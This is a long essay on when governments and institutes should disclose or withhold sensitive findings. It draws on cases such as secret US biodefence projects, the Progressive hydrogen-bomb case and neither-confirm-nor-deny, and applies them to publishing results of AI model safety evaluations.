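Officials called the American projects defensive because you can't test a vaccine against a strain you don't have, or prepare for a bomb without knowing how far it spreads its contents. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 partly supports their argument, since it lets countries keep germs for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", in types and quantities that fit those purposes. But it bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. A State Department official argued that this barred even a partial model of a germ bomb, whatever the reason for building it. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House disagreed, and the officials involved never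 reached a consensus.

The dispute shows why secrecy was so damaging. A fermenter looks the same whether its owner is testing a detector or preparing an attack, so outsiders have to infer the purpose from the owner's behaviour, and a country with a weapons programme would hide the work. The Soviet Union and Iraq had both falsely insisted that their programmes were defensive. According to Miller and colleagues, some officials in the Clinton administration feared that the projects, if revealed, would look like a secret return to the weapons that President Nixon had given up in 1969. The officials also admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done the same three things.

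James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, thought the research "foolish, but not illegal". He would have done it openly, as evidence of good intentions. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), an editorial in the chemical and biological weapons journal *The CBW Conventions Bulletin*, similarly argued that other states would generally be reassured if a government routinely declared the location and general nature of its biodefence work, but that a leak of the same facts could provoke dangerous work elsewhere.

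Clarke defended the secrecy by saying that hostile countries should learn as little as possible about American defences. But when reporters pressed her, she said she did not think the level of detail revealed had harmed the programme. The government could therefore have announced at least as much as the newspaper printed. It was already partly open about Project Jefferson, since Clarke said that only the project's details were classified, not its existence.

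Such an announcement would have required somebody in the government to know about all three projects. The Pentagon had not told the White House about the factory, and officials said President Clinton had never been briefed on any of the work, so his administration could not have given a reliable assurance.

The diplomatic damage is hard to measure. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, found that European governments had said nothing in public, but one European official told him privately that the disclosures would make it "much easier for others to claim" that their own work was legitimate biodefence. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US arms control agency, called the government's reading of the treaty a gross misrepresentation. Leonard expected little to come of it, because arguable violations rarely become big issues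 unless some country has another reason to raise them.

In November 2001 the United States accused Iran and five other countries of running biological weapons programmes, and Iran's reply cited the secret American projects, as Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002) report in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*. The *New York Times* had reported on the projects a week before the attacks of 11 September, and the Acronym Institute reports that American allies privately said their sympathy after the attacks had overshadowed their anger. The muted reaction is therefore weak evidence that the secrecy did no harm.

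### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The treaty's members already had a way to declare such work. They agreed at conferences in 1986 and 1991 to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. According to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*, the United States left that project out of its declarations.

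These declarations are politically but not legally binding, and no international body checks them. For decades, fewer than half of the treaty's members sent one in a typical year, and some governments still share theirs only with other members. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union filed declarations that omitted the enormous germ-weapons programme it was running. A declaration can therefore show that a government is willing to describe some of its work, but not that the description is complete.

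In 2001 negotiators had a draft protocol that would have made declarations compulsory and added ways to check them. According to Zanders and colleagues, it provided for up to 120 randomly selected visits a year, with no more than seven in any one country, and for investigations of suspected violations. The Bush administration rejected the draft that July, arguing that visits would probably miss a weapons site because it can be small, temporary and indistinguishable from a legitimate one.

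The administration also thought that complete declarations would expose sensitive defence work, while declarations that allowed omissions would let a cheat hide its weapons programme. Officials told the *New York Times* that keeping the secret projects hidden was a significant reason for rejecting the protocol. Clarke said "Absolutely not" when a reporter suggested a connection, but she then listed the exposure of American biodefence among her objections to the protocol.

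The dilemma is real for technical details, such as those of a strain that defeats the current vaccine. It is much weaker for a project's existence and location. The United States could have declared both for all three of its projects without telling an enemy how to defeat a defence.

Nuclear declarations have worked better because inspectors have more to measure. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that producing bomb material gives off detectable emissions or requires large installations, although final assembly of a weapon can happen in a small laboratory. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest monitoring systems. But an earlier system, which focused on declared sites, repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb despite inspections.

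A published AI evaluation has the same gap. It covers the model that a developer submitted, but gives the public no information about a more capable model that the developer may be using internally. Once a model is on sale, though, other researchers can repeat at least some of the tests, which nobody outside the US government could do with the bomblet.

### Revealing a capability to deter

A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. But some weapons stop working when the enemy learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls these clandestine capabilities. Unlike a new tank, a method of breaking into a rival's missile controls may stop working once the rival reads about it, because the rival can repair the flaw it exploits.

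A government can try to avoid the problem by announcing the capability and keeping the method secret, but the rival may think it is bluffing. A demonstration is more convincing but gives the rival more information to use. Researchers had generally assumed that states would therefore keep such capabilities hidden. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes do better to reveal them.

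Their conditions concern what the state would lose. It should ask whether it has other ways of doing the same job, and how easily the rival could fix the weakness. In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin Long set these out as a two-by-two table, which comes to roughly this:

| | The rival could fix the weakness quickly | A fix would take the rival a long time |
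|---|---|---|
| The state has no other way of doing the job | Conceal | Depends on how sure the state is about the delay |
| The state has several ways of doing the job | Depends on how much it would miss this one | Reveal |

Timing also affects the decision. In a major war, a state will use its capabilities rather than reveal them. In a crisis, revealing a capability may make the rival back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. Long thinks revealing a capability is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence which forces the rival builds and the state has time to secure a lasting political gain.

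American submarine tracking shows how the choice between publishing and secrecy can change. In the 1960s the US Navy learned to follow Soviet nuclear missile submarines very well. It kept this ability secret because it had few other ways to get the same warning of a Soviet attack, and it expected that the Soviets could make their submarines harder to follow by making them quieter. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American sailor, eventually gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where their own forces could protect them.

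By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its ability to track Soviet submarines, and it now believed that the Soviets would find it very hard to build quiet ones even if they knew they were vulnerable. Admirals began to discuss submarine tracking in testimony to Congress. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American industrial power that was too high to climb. Long judges the policy "fairly effective". The evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim, because it is difficult to separate the effect of the testimony from the other strains on the Soviet Union in those years.

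Invented figures can illustrate when a state should give up a secret advantage to deter a rival. Suppose that the state would lose 1,000 units in a war, or 900 if it could use a secret capability, and that the chance of war over the next decade is 10 per cent. Its expected loss is 0.10 × 900, or 90. If it reveals the capability, the rival has an even chance of finding a counter, so the average loss in a war rises to 950. Revealing is still the better choice if it lowers the chance of war to less than about 9.5 per cent, because 0.095 × 950 is roughly 90. When a war would be very damaging, a small deterrent effect can outweigh the loss of a good weapon. But if the rival becomes alarmed and arms faster, and the chance of war rises to 11 per cent, the expected loss grows to 104.5.

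James Holmes of the Naval War College accepts most of this but objects to treating the choice as all or nothing. In *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), he distinguishes the ability to do something from the machine that does it. A navy could convince its rivals that it can hit ships from a certain distance while keeping the technical data on its missile secret. Holmes also warns that a weapon too secret to practise with may work badly in war. He is less clear about how to persuade a sceptical rival without revealing the technical data.

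*Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020), an exchange between Green and Long and two critics, discusses the risk that the technology will spread. The two-by-two table omits this risk and covers only whether the rival can *counter* a capability. The rival, or a third country that nobody was trying to deter, may also copy it. A capability that the target would need ten years to counter might still be unwise to reveal if five other governments could build it in two years.

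A state can also benefit from a rival's reaction. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, points out that a state may reveal something to make its competitors spend money on countermeasures based on an incomplete understanding of the threat. Deception can help. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect, and according to one of the CIA's planners it also fed them misleading information about the technology. Such deception may strengthen deterrence, but a government known for planting false technical information will find it harder to reassure anyone later.

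### Iraq's ambiguity and the American warhead count

The Duelfer Report (2004), by the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical weapons in 1991 and found no stockpiles from a renewed programme. Saddam Hussein wanted to reassure the United Nations that he had disarmed, so that it would lift its sanctions. But he also wanted to deter Iran by letting it suspect that he still had chemical weapons, which he thought had helped him survive their war of 1980 to 1988.

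Iraq needed Washington to believe it had disarmed and Tehran to believe it had not, but any evidence thorough enough to convince Washington would also have shown Tehran that Iraq was weak. Saddam Hussein told an FBI interviewer after his capture that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to readmit inspectors.

Much of what we know about Saddam Hussein's motives comes from what he and his aides said in captivity, so we should treat it with some caution. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, gives another reason why he obstructed inspections in the 1990s: they might reveal information that put his life at risk. The two explanations are compatible, and in both, the facts that would have reassured the Americans were useful to somebody who wanted to attack him.

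Iraq had also lost its credibility by then. It had denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995, by which time inspectors had strong evidence of one. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons left. This was largely true, but American officials treated the gaps in the declaration as proof of concealment. They had no reason to think that Iraq would have admitted to having banned weapons, so its denial was weak evidence that it had none.

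Publishing the number of American nuclear warheads can both reassure and deter. In May 2010, at the start of a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Obama administration announced that the US stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. It argued that openness about stockpiles would help to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons and lead to further reductions. The fall was meant to reassure countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of disarmament, while the remaining warheads were still more than enough to deter an attack.

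The announcement gave rivals little they could use. Independent analysts had already estimated the total at about 5,100, and the number did not reveal where the warheads were or how they worked. The Trump administration released the figure for 2017 but refused to release those for 2018 and 2019, saying only that it had decided not to declassify them. In October 2021 the Biden administration published both, along with the 2020 figure, and repeated the argument that openness supports non-proliferation and disarmament. It published no further figure until July 2024, when it gave the total for September 2023 as 3,748.

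The missing years turned out to include a small rise, from 3,785 warheads in 2018 to 3,805 in 2019. The rise can't explain why the administration first refused to publish, since the 2018 figure was lower than the one before it. But a foreign government could easily suspect that Washington publishes the number only when it is falling. Nobody outside the government can count the whole stockpile, so the figure's credibility depends on publishing it regularly.

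### Secret government testing of AI models

The White House faced the same problem with AI in August 2026, when Axios reported that the administration would not publish its updated framework for voluntary testing of advanced models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, objected that this defeated the purpose of testing. The public already has the developer's word that a model is safe. A government test adds something if it gives people a second opinion they have reason to trust, but they can't judge that opinion without knowing who gave it and by what criteria.

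According to the report that Cato discusses, the framework would not reveal which companies it covers, how evaluators reach their conclusions, or which "trusted partners" can use the models early. Cato argues that people will then suspect favouritism whether the government approves a model or finds it unsafe. Secrecy would therefore weaken the government's warnings as well as its reassurances. An official with good evidence that a model is dangerous will find it harder to defend a delay if the company's supporters can call the decision political.

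Cato accepts that evaluators should withhold anything that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but it objects to hiding harmless information as well, such as the definition of a covered model. A criminal gains little from that definition, but without it the public can't tell whether a model that has just gone on sale should have been through the tests.

A columnist at the news site Semafor argues for keeping the results private. The columnist thinks nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to show the government what upcoming models can do. Companies are to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release. Early knowledge of a model's abilities in cyberattack and defence could be strategically valuable, and a government would want to keep it to itself. The columnist concedes that a secret process does not inspire public confidence.

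Cato discusses a test meant to reassure the public, while Semafor describes something closer to intelligence gathering. Semafor's argument is strong for particular findings. If a model discovers an unknown flaw in software that a rival's military uses, the rival could repair it quickly once it learned of the flaw, and Green and Long's conditions favour concealment if the government has no other way into that software. If American hospitals use the same software, the government should tell the people who can repair it, which it can do without telling everyone.

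The argument is much weaker for the model's general level of ability. The head start lasts about 30 days if the release goes ahead on time, because customers and foreign researchers can then test the model themselves. The argument hardly applies to the framework's rules. The government could publish its criteria and the number of models it has tested while keeping the flaws secret, and people would have better grounds for believing it. If it publishes nothing, it can still use the tests to prepare its own defences, but it should not expect them to calm anyone. People who know that a test took place will draw their own conclusions from the silence.

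### Whom a published evaluation could deter

A criminal might give up if he learned that a model would probably refuse to help him, or that the developer would probably trace him. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers open 50 accounts and pose as criminals who want help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until he pays. The developer blocks 45 of the accounts and correctly links 40 of them to the people who opened them. Publishing those two numbers could discourage a real criminal. But if the developer also described the behaviour that gave the testers away, the criminal would learn what to avoid and could change his habits in a day. The developer should therefore publish the rates and keep the method secret, much as Holmes suggests for missiles.

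How much crime this prevents depends on the alternatives. If the criminal can download an unmonitored model that helps him nearly as much, he will probably use that instead, and the published result will protect the developer's reputation more than it protects victims. The result deters best when the monitored model is much better than anything he could run on his own computer, because he would lose a lot by giving it up.

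Publishing to deter criminals can also make it harder to reassure the public. If the safeguards had stopped only five of the 50 accounts, publishing that number immediately would encourage criminals to try. But an institute that publishes strong results and withholds weak ones gives the public no reason to trust the strong ones. The institute can reduce this conflict by committing, before it knows the result, to publish any failures after the developer has fixed them.

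A rival state is harder to deter in this way. A report that an American model is very good at finding software flaws might persuade the rival that a cyberattack would fail or bring severe retaliation, but it might also persuade the rival to build a similar model as fast as it can. The cases from 2001 suggest that states often respond by copying. The Pentagon read about a new Russian anthrax strain and planned to make its own, and the CIA built a copy of a Soviet bomblet because it could not get a real one. Both agencies said their work was defensive, and a rival that rushed to match an American model would probably say the same.

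In the 1980s the United States had some reason to think that the Soviets could not catch up in submarines. An evaluation can discourage a rival in the same way only if the rival believes it can't catch up, and a high score may instead show it that the goal is within reach. A model on general sale is a particularly poor deterrent because the rival may be able to use it too. Deterrence is therefore a weak reason for an institute to publish what such a model could do in an attack. Publishing evidence that the developer's safeguards work is more promising, because it may deter some criminals and gives a rival less reason to race.

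## How silence or censorship can confirm a secret

Suppose the institute decides that its study is too dangerous to publish and says nothing. Its 100 volunteers and the developer know that it ran a trial, and a few journalists have probably heard. Suppose also that the institute published reports on the previous eight models it tested and found all of them harmless. These people can then guess roughly what the unpublished study found.

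Forced confirmation occurs when an organisation's silence, denial, redaction or lawsuit reveals to outsiders what it meant to hide. Outsiders first learn that evidence exists. They also know, or can guess, what the organisation does when the evidence is harmless, so when it does something different, they look for a reason. By then, claiming that all is well would be a lie, refusing to comment would add to the silence, and explaining honestly would reveal the result.

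### What a missing report is worth as evidence

How much outsiders learn from a missing report depends on how often the institute withholds reports for dull reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 per cent of models give alarming results, and the institute never publishes those. It publishes most harmless results, but 10 per cent of them never appear because a trial broke down or the staff ran out of time. Someone who knows that the institute tested a model, and sees no report, can calculate:

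P(alarming, given silence) = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.71

If 20 of 100 tested models had alarming results, and no report was published for those 20 or for 8 others, then 20 of the 28 unreported results would be alarming. The absence of a report would therefore raise the chance that a model's result was alarming from 20 to about 71 per cent.

| Share of harmless results that go unpublished (invented) | Chance that a missing report was alarming |
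|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| All | 20% |

The more reliably an institute publishes good news, the more readers can infer from a missing report. If it published nothing, readers could infer nothing from its silence, but it couldn't reassure them either.

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, found the general result behind this in 1981. They considered a seller that may stay silent about its goods but can't lie, because buyers can check whatever it shows them, and concluded that it will end up revealing everything.

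Suppose developers' models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, with 100 the safest. If no developer publishes its score, customers assume the average, 50, so every developer with a score above 50 gains by publishing. Customers then infer that the silent developers score below 50 and lower their estimate for them to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 12.5. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

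The institute has nothing to sell, and it withholds alarming results to keep them from attackers. But developers want customers, and if the institute's silence makes customers fear the worst, a developer whose model did only moderately badly will want to publish its own score. The models that still have no published result will then look worse, so the institute's silence can reveal more even if its own practice stays the same.

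Unravelling depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure is cheap, that outsiders can check it, and that they know there is something to disclose. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the last assumption by considering managers who may or may not have news about their company. If investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with none, so unravelling stops partway.

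If scores are spread evenly as before, but one developer in four never ran the test and customers don't know which, developers who scored below about 33 will stay silent. They make up another quarter of the total and average about 17, while the untested models would average 50. Customers therefore estimate a silent developer's score at about 33, so silence helps a developer who scored 30 but hurts one who scored 40.

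The institute could get some of the same protection by testing half of all new models, chosen at random, and never saying which. Suppose that out of 100 models, it leaves 50 untested, withholds alarming results for ten, and fails to publish four harmless reports for mundane reasons. That makes 64 models without a report, of which 20 are dangerous: the ten with alarming results and another ten that were never tested. A model without a report then has a 31 per cent chance of being dangerous, instead of 71. But the protection lasts only until somebody learns that a particular test took place, and one talkative volunteer could reveal that. A government that tests every powerful model before release never has this protection, because everyone knows that a result exists.

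### Fission disappears from the journals

The physicists who stopped publishing on fission in 1940 left a silence that people abroad could notice. Mark and Scher note that Fermi later said physicists, not generals or security officers, had begun the secrecy, and that he held Szilard mostly responsible. The first decisions to hold back papers, from February 1940, were informal. Later that year Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee under the National Research Council, and journal editors began sending it papers on fission before printing them.

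The committee could protect individual results, but a subject that had filled the journals in 1939 largely vanished from them, and even the general press noticed. During the war, *Time* magazine reported that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new research that was not secret. It also reported in the same item that scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and that atom-smashing research at the University of California had become secret.

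The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had a personal reason to watch for American papers, because in 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. American physicists published nothing in response. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the man who later led the Soviet bomb programme, as saying that this "complete lack of any American response" helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. But Golovin said this many years later, when he knew that the Americans had been developing one.

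Soviet nuclear research stopped in 1941 because most of the physicists had moved to war work. Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, argued to a panel of the Academy of Sciences that the work should resume. The panel was interested but made no decision. He then discovered that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the bomb himself, recounted this in The New York Review of Books, in a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet programme.

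Flerov was right, but his evidence was weaker than it looks in hindsight. His own colleagues had stopped nuclear research for an ordinary reason, and American physicists were also leaving for radar and other war work. He had to judge that these departures could not explain the silence. It probably helped that the silence was so complete, since a shortage of physicists would have reduced the number of papers but not to zero.

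It is also doubtful that the letter achieved much. Peierls wrote that it was unclear whether it would have made a difference by itself. According to Military Review's *Unread pages*, Soviet leaders had known about British and American atomic work since at least the autumn of 1941, about six months before Flerov wrote to Stalin, and they issued their first order on uranium research in September 1942. An archive's summary of a later letter by Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, says Soviet scientists and intelligence reports both pushed Stalin into starting the programme. The missing papers may have made the spies' reports easier to believe, but the Soviets would very likely have started the programme without that clue.

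Flerov could infer from the gap in the journals that the Americans probably thought a bomb was worth pursuing, but not that graphite would work as a moderator or that a reactor would produce plutonium, the results Szilard had tried hardest to hold back. The physicists' silence hinted that the project existed, but protecting its findings was probably worth that risk. A steady supply of dull papers on nuclear physics would have hidden the gap, but many of the people who could have written them were busy building the bomb.

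The same problem can arise when secrecy ends, because a request to release a particular result shows that the result matters. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement in favour of publishing research that physicists had withheld during the war. The statement did not ask for any particular result to be released and said only that "there is much that can be disclosed at the present time".

### The sentence missing from the Smyth Report

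If a single sentence disappears from a text, readers with an earlier copy can see exactly what somebody is hiding, whereas they have to guess if a whole subject disappears. The Smyth Report, which the American government issued partly to set limits on what people could say about the bomb, came out in two versions within weeks. The Army printed about 1,000 copies of the first in August 1945, and Princeton University Press published a tidier edition in September. Most of the changes were cosmetic, such as full names in place of initials.

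One change concerned "poisoning", in which some products of fission make a chain reaction harder to sustain. The August version stated that an unforeseen effect of this kind had very nearly prevented the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, from operating. Groves had considered the subject a borderline secret but let it be published. Somebody then reconsidered, and the Princeton edition omitted the sentence.

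Kramish found this sentence word for word in the Russian translation, although the translators claimed to have used the Princeton edition and other details in their text suggest that they had. He concluded that at least one technically trained person had studied the report closely. He thought Soviet readers were very unlikely to have overlooked any of the passages that American officials hoped they would miss.

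A reader who compared the editions could learn more than the sentence said. It had appeared in August among thousands of others in a long technical book, and by the end of September it was one of the very few that the American government had tried to take back. That gave a Soviet reactor designer good reason to study poisoning before building anything.

No Soviet designer is known to have reasoned this way. The translators may have just wanted a complete text, and the Soviets had better sources than the book. According to Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, Fuchs and another spy, Ted Hall, gave them the design of the Nagasaki bomb. Still, by September it would have been safer to leave the sentence in, because deleting it did no good. Copies of the first version were already in circulation, and the British edition of 1945 and an American government reprint of 1947 apparently kept the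 sentence.

If an institute posts a report online and replaces it with a shorter one a week later, web archives may have saved the first version. Anyone with both versions can use software to see in seconds what was removed.

### The Progressive and the hydrogen bomb

A government that goes to court to stop an article has to explain why the article is dangerous, and its explanation may confirm that the article is accurate.

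In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Wisconsin with a circulation of about 40,000, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland to investigate government secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few science courses at university, spent six months reading, interviewing officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. He then wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

The editors sent a draft to four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago. In *Born Secret*, their book about the case, DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) recall finding serious technical errors along with some ideas that seemed to have merit. They could not tell how closely Morland's account matched a real weapon or what it left out. A foreign weapons scientist who obtained the draft would have had the same difficulty.

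On 27 February 1979 the magazine delivered the article to the Department of Energy with a letter asking it to verify the technical accuracy. The department had no safe response. Saying the article was accurate would confirm its contents, correcting mistakes would improve it, and asking for cuts would show which passages were important. If the department declined to comment, the article would appear as written.

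On 2 March officials met the editors, told them that the article contained Restricted Data, and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Erwin Knoll, the editor, replied that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's limited background could so easily find what the officials described as perhaps America's most important secret. The officials had thus partly confirmed the article's accuracy before anyone went to court. The editors refused the offer, the government sued on 8 March, and a judge temporarily stopped publication the next day.

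To win, the government had to show that publication would cause serious harm. A badly wrong account of the bomb would have caused little harm, so the government's witnesses had to swear that Morland was broadly right, and some did so in public affidavits. The four physicists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, which The Michigan Daily (1979), a student newspaper, printed that July. They wrote that unofficial copies of the article would inevitably circulate, that some had already reached Australia, and that the government had now certified them as credible. One of the four had also warned officials that the page references in his own public affidavit could lead readers to classified ideas, but the officials left the references in. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but several student newspapers published it anyway.

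In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on 26 March. In his public findings, he described Morland's article as "more comprehensive, accurate, and detailed" than anything in the open literature, and added that no correct description of the type of design used in American weapons was public. These findings gave foreign governments strong evidence that the article was worth taking seriously.

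Warren feared that the article would help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys". He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, since building one takes a large industry and many capable scientists. By his reasoning, the official confirmation was also dangerous, because such a country could learn from it which design worked, something it could not have learned from Morland alone.

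DeVolpi and colleagues go further and argue that Morland's material had essentially no value to another country without official verification. They had supported the magazine in court, and they probably exaggerate, since a good weapons team could have tested his ideas with its own calculations. But the physicist Hans Bethe partly supports their claim in an affidavit for the government, where he swore he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew the concepts in the article. If he was right, few outsiders could have recognised that Morland had described them correctly.

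The government might still have had good reason to sue. Without a suit, the article would have come out within weeks, and officials could not be sure that foreign readers would doubt it. They also wanted to set a precedent. When a newspaper editor asked James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, whether the case was about the precedent or the article itself, he said it was about both.

The lawsuit delayed publication by about half a year. During that time, researchers found a weapons report that the government had declassified by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, wrote another senator a letter that included his own hydrogen bomb design. Hansen had been running a contest to design a bomb from public sources. He submitted the entries to the Department of Energy for clearance, and the first one it classified would win. In effect, he was using the department's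 censors to find out which designs were worth hiding. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped its case.

When The Progressive published the article, its editors claimed that the attempt to suppress it had disclosed far more technical information than the article contained. They had an obvious interest in saying so. But the government's own lawyers told the court that some of the material they had filed under seal to stop publication was more sensitive than the article, according to *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, a press report from the time.

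A private settlement would have revealed less. The Federation of American Scientists had urged one, and Warren offered the parties a panel of mediators, including weapons scientists and people from the media, all with security clearances. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction the same day.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015), the Department of Energy asked Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, to make extensive changes to his history of the weapon, but did not try to force the changes or block the book. After the *New York Times* reported the dispute in 2015, the book went to the top of Amazon's physics list. So even a request for changes can attract readers to a text, though in Ford's case no judge publicly ruled that the text was accurate.

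### Denials and delays

An organisation can also reveal a secret by answering some questions and not others. Suppose a journalist asks the institute every few months whether its latest test showed that a model could help novices make biological weapons. The press officer truthfully says no three times, and the fourth time declines to comment. The journalist can now reasonably suspect that the answer is yes. The mistake was the first "no", which seemed harmless at the time. Some agencies avoid this problem by neither confirming nor denying anything of the kind, even when the truth would reflect well on them.

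What people do can give a result away as well. If the institute privately warns the developer, and the developer postpones its launch, outsiders will wonder why. Suppose, with invented figures, that developers postpone 60 per cent of launches after an alarming result and 15 per cent after a harmless one. If 20 per cent of results are alarming, a delay raises the chance of an alarming one to 50 per cent:

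P(alarming, given a delay) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.5

If the institute has also published no report, and the figures from the earlier example apply, the chance rises to about 91 per cent. That assumes the two signs are independent, but a software fault that delays a harmless model could easily delay the institute's report too. Even if the institute has prepared a careful reply to journalists, a delay in the developer's release can still reveal the institute's secret.

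Each sign has possible innocent explanations, and how much it reveals depends on how believable they are.

| Channel | What outsiders might see | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | No report on a model that the institute tested | The trial broke down |
| Visible gap | A report that covers cyberattack and chemistry but skips biology | The biology tests started late |
| Denial that it can't repeat | "No" about three models and "no comment" about the fourth | The institute has a new press policy |
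| Legal action | The institute sues a volunteer who plans to publish | It enforces every confidentiality agreement |
| Change in behaviour | The developer postpones its launch | Engineers found an ordinary fault |

Legal action doesn't have to reveal as much as it did in 1979. If the institute sues a volunteer for breaking a confidentiality agreement, it may only have to prove that he broke it. The lawsuit can leave open whether his account of the trial is accurate, as long as the institute would also have sued over a harmless result.

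### How little a guess may reveal

Even at 71 per cent, almost three in ten of the missing reports would have been harmless, and the developers of those models would suffer unfairly. Outsiders also have to guess how the institute usually behaves. If they assume it loses 10 per cent of its harmless reports but it really loses 30 per cent, the correct figure is about 45 per cent. A signed statement from the institute that a model is dangerous would be much stronger evidence.

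An outsider who guesses correctly that the result was alarming still doesn't know which task the model helped with, how much it helped, or where the novices had been stuck. The guess is mainly an attention hazard, so it may raise N in the earlier formula but does little to improve each group's chance of success.

Withholding the details of a study can still keep them secret after everybody has guessed the main result, though officials may be tempted to publish the rest at that point. Flerov guessed correctly that the Americans had a secret project, but he still couldn't learn from the journals that graphite would work.

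## Disclosure rules fixed before the result is known

Outsiders can infer bad news from an organisation's silence because they know it would have published good news. The organisation can prevent this with a disclosure rule, which is a policy on which results of a certain kind to publish, when, and in how much detail. It sets the rule before it has any such results, announces it, and then treats reassuring and alarming results the same way.

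The condition for success is exact:

odds of an alarming result after silence = odds before × P(silence if alarming) / P(silence if reassuring)

If silence is equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and silence does not change the chance of an alarming result. In the earlier example the fraction was 10, so silence raised that chance from 20 to 71 per cent.

If an institute announces a new policy of silence a week after finishing a trial, people will treat the announcement as a clue about the trial's result. A rule adopted the year before gives them no clue, because nobody knew the result then.

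### Nuclear weapons on Navy ships

During the Cold War, only some American warships carried nuclear weapons. If officers had truthfully said "no" about the ships without them, a Soviet admiral could have inferred that the ships they refused to answer about were carrying them. Officers instead gave the same answer about every ship, known as "neither confirm nor deny".

The Department of Defense's current guidance, *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023), requires officials who are asked where nuclear weapons are to reply that it is US policy to "neither confirm nor deny the presence or absence of nuclear weapons" at any location, even when people think the answer is obvious. If officials could make exceptions for obvious cases, they would have to decide each time what counted as obvious, and each decision would give a clue about where the weapons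 were. The official reasons for the policy are to keep useful information from enemies, strengthen deterrence, and protect the weapons against sabotage and terrorism.

Kristensen (2006), in *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy*, argues that the policy's real use was political. Many allies had laws or policies against nuclear weapons on their territory but also wanted close ties with the United States. As long as nobody said whether a visiting ship carried nuclear weapons, their governments could ignore the possibility that it did.

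David Lange's Labour government, elected in New Zealand in July 1984, banned nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed ships. According to the Ministry for Culture and Heritage's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, the United States tested the ban late that year by requesting a visit for the Buchanan, a destroyer from 1962 that was unlikely to be carrying nuclear weapons. New Zealand's officials also thought it "most unlikely" that the ship was carrying them, as The Spinoff's *‘Turd in a punchbowl’* reports, but Geoffrey Palmer, the deputy prime minister, considered their advice "inherently ambiguous" as long as the United States would neither confirm nor deny that its ships had nuclear weapons aboard. The Los Angeles Times (1985) noted that the ban in practice excluded every American naval ship that could carry nuclear weapons, whether or not it was carrying any.

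On 4 February 1985 New Zealand refused the visit. Within days the United States cut its visible military and intelligence ties with the country, and Secretary of State George Shultz confirmed that the American security guarantee was over.

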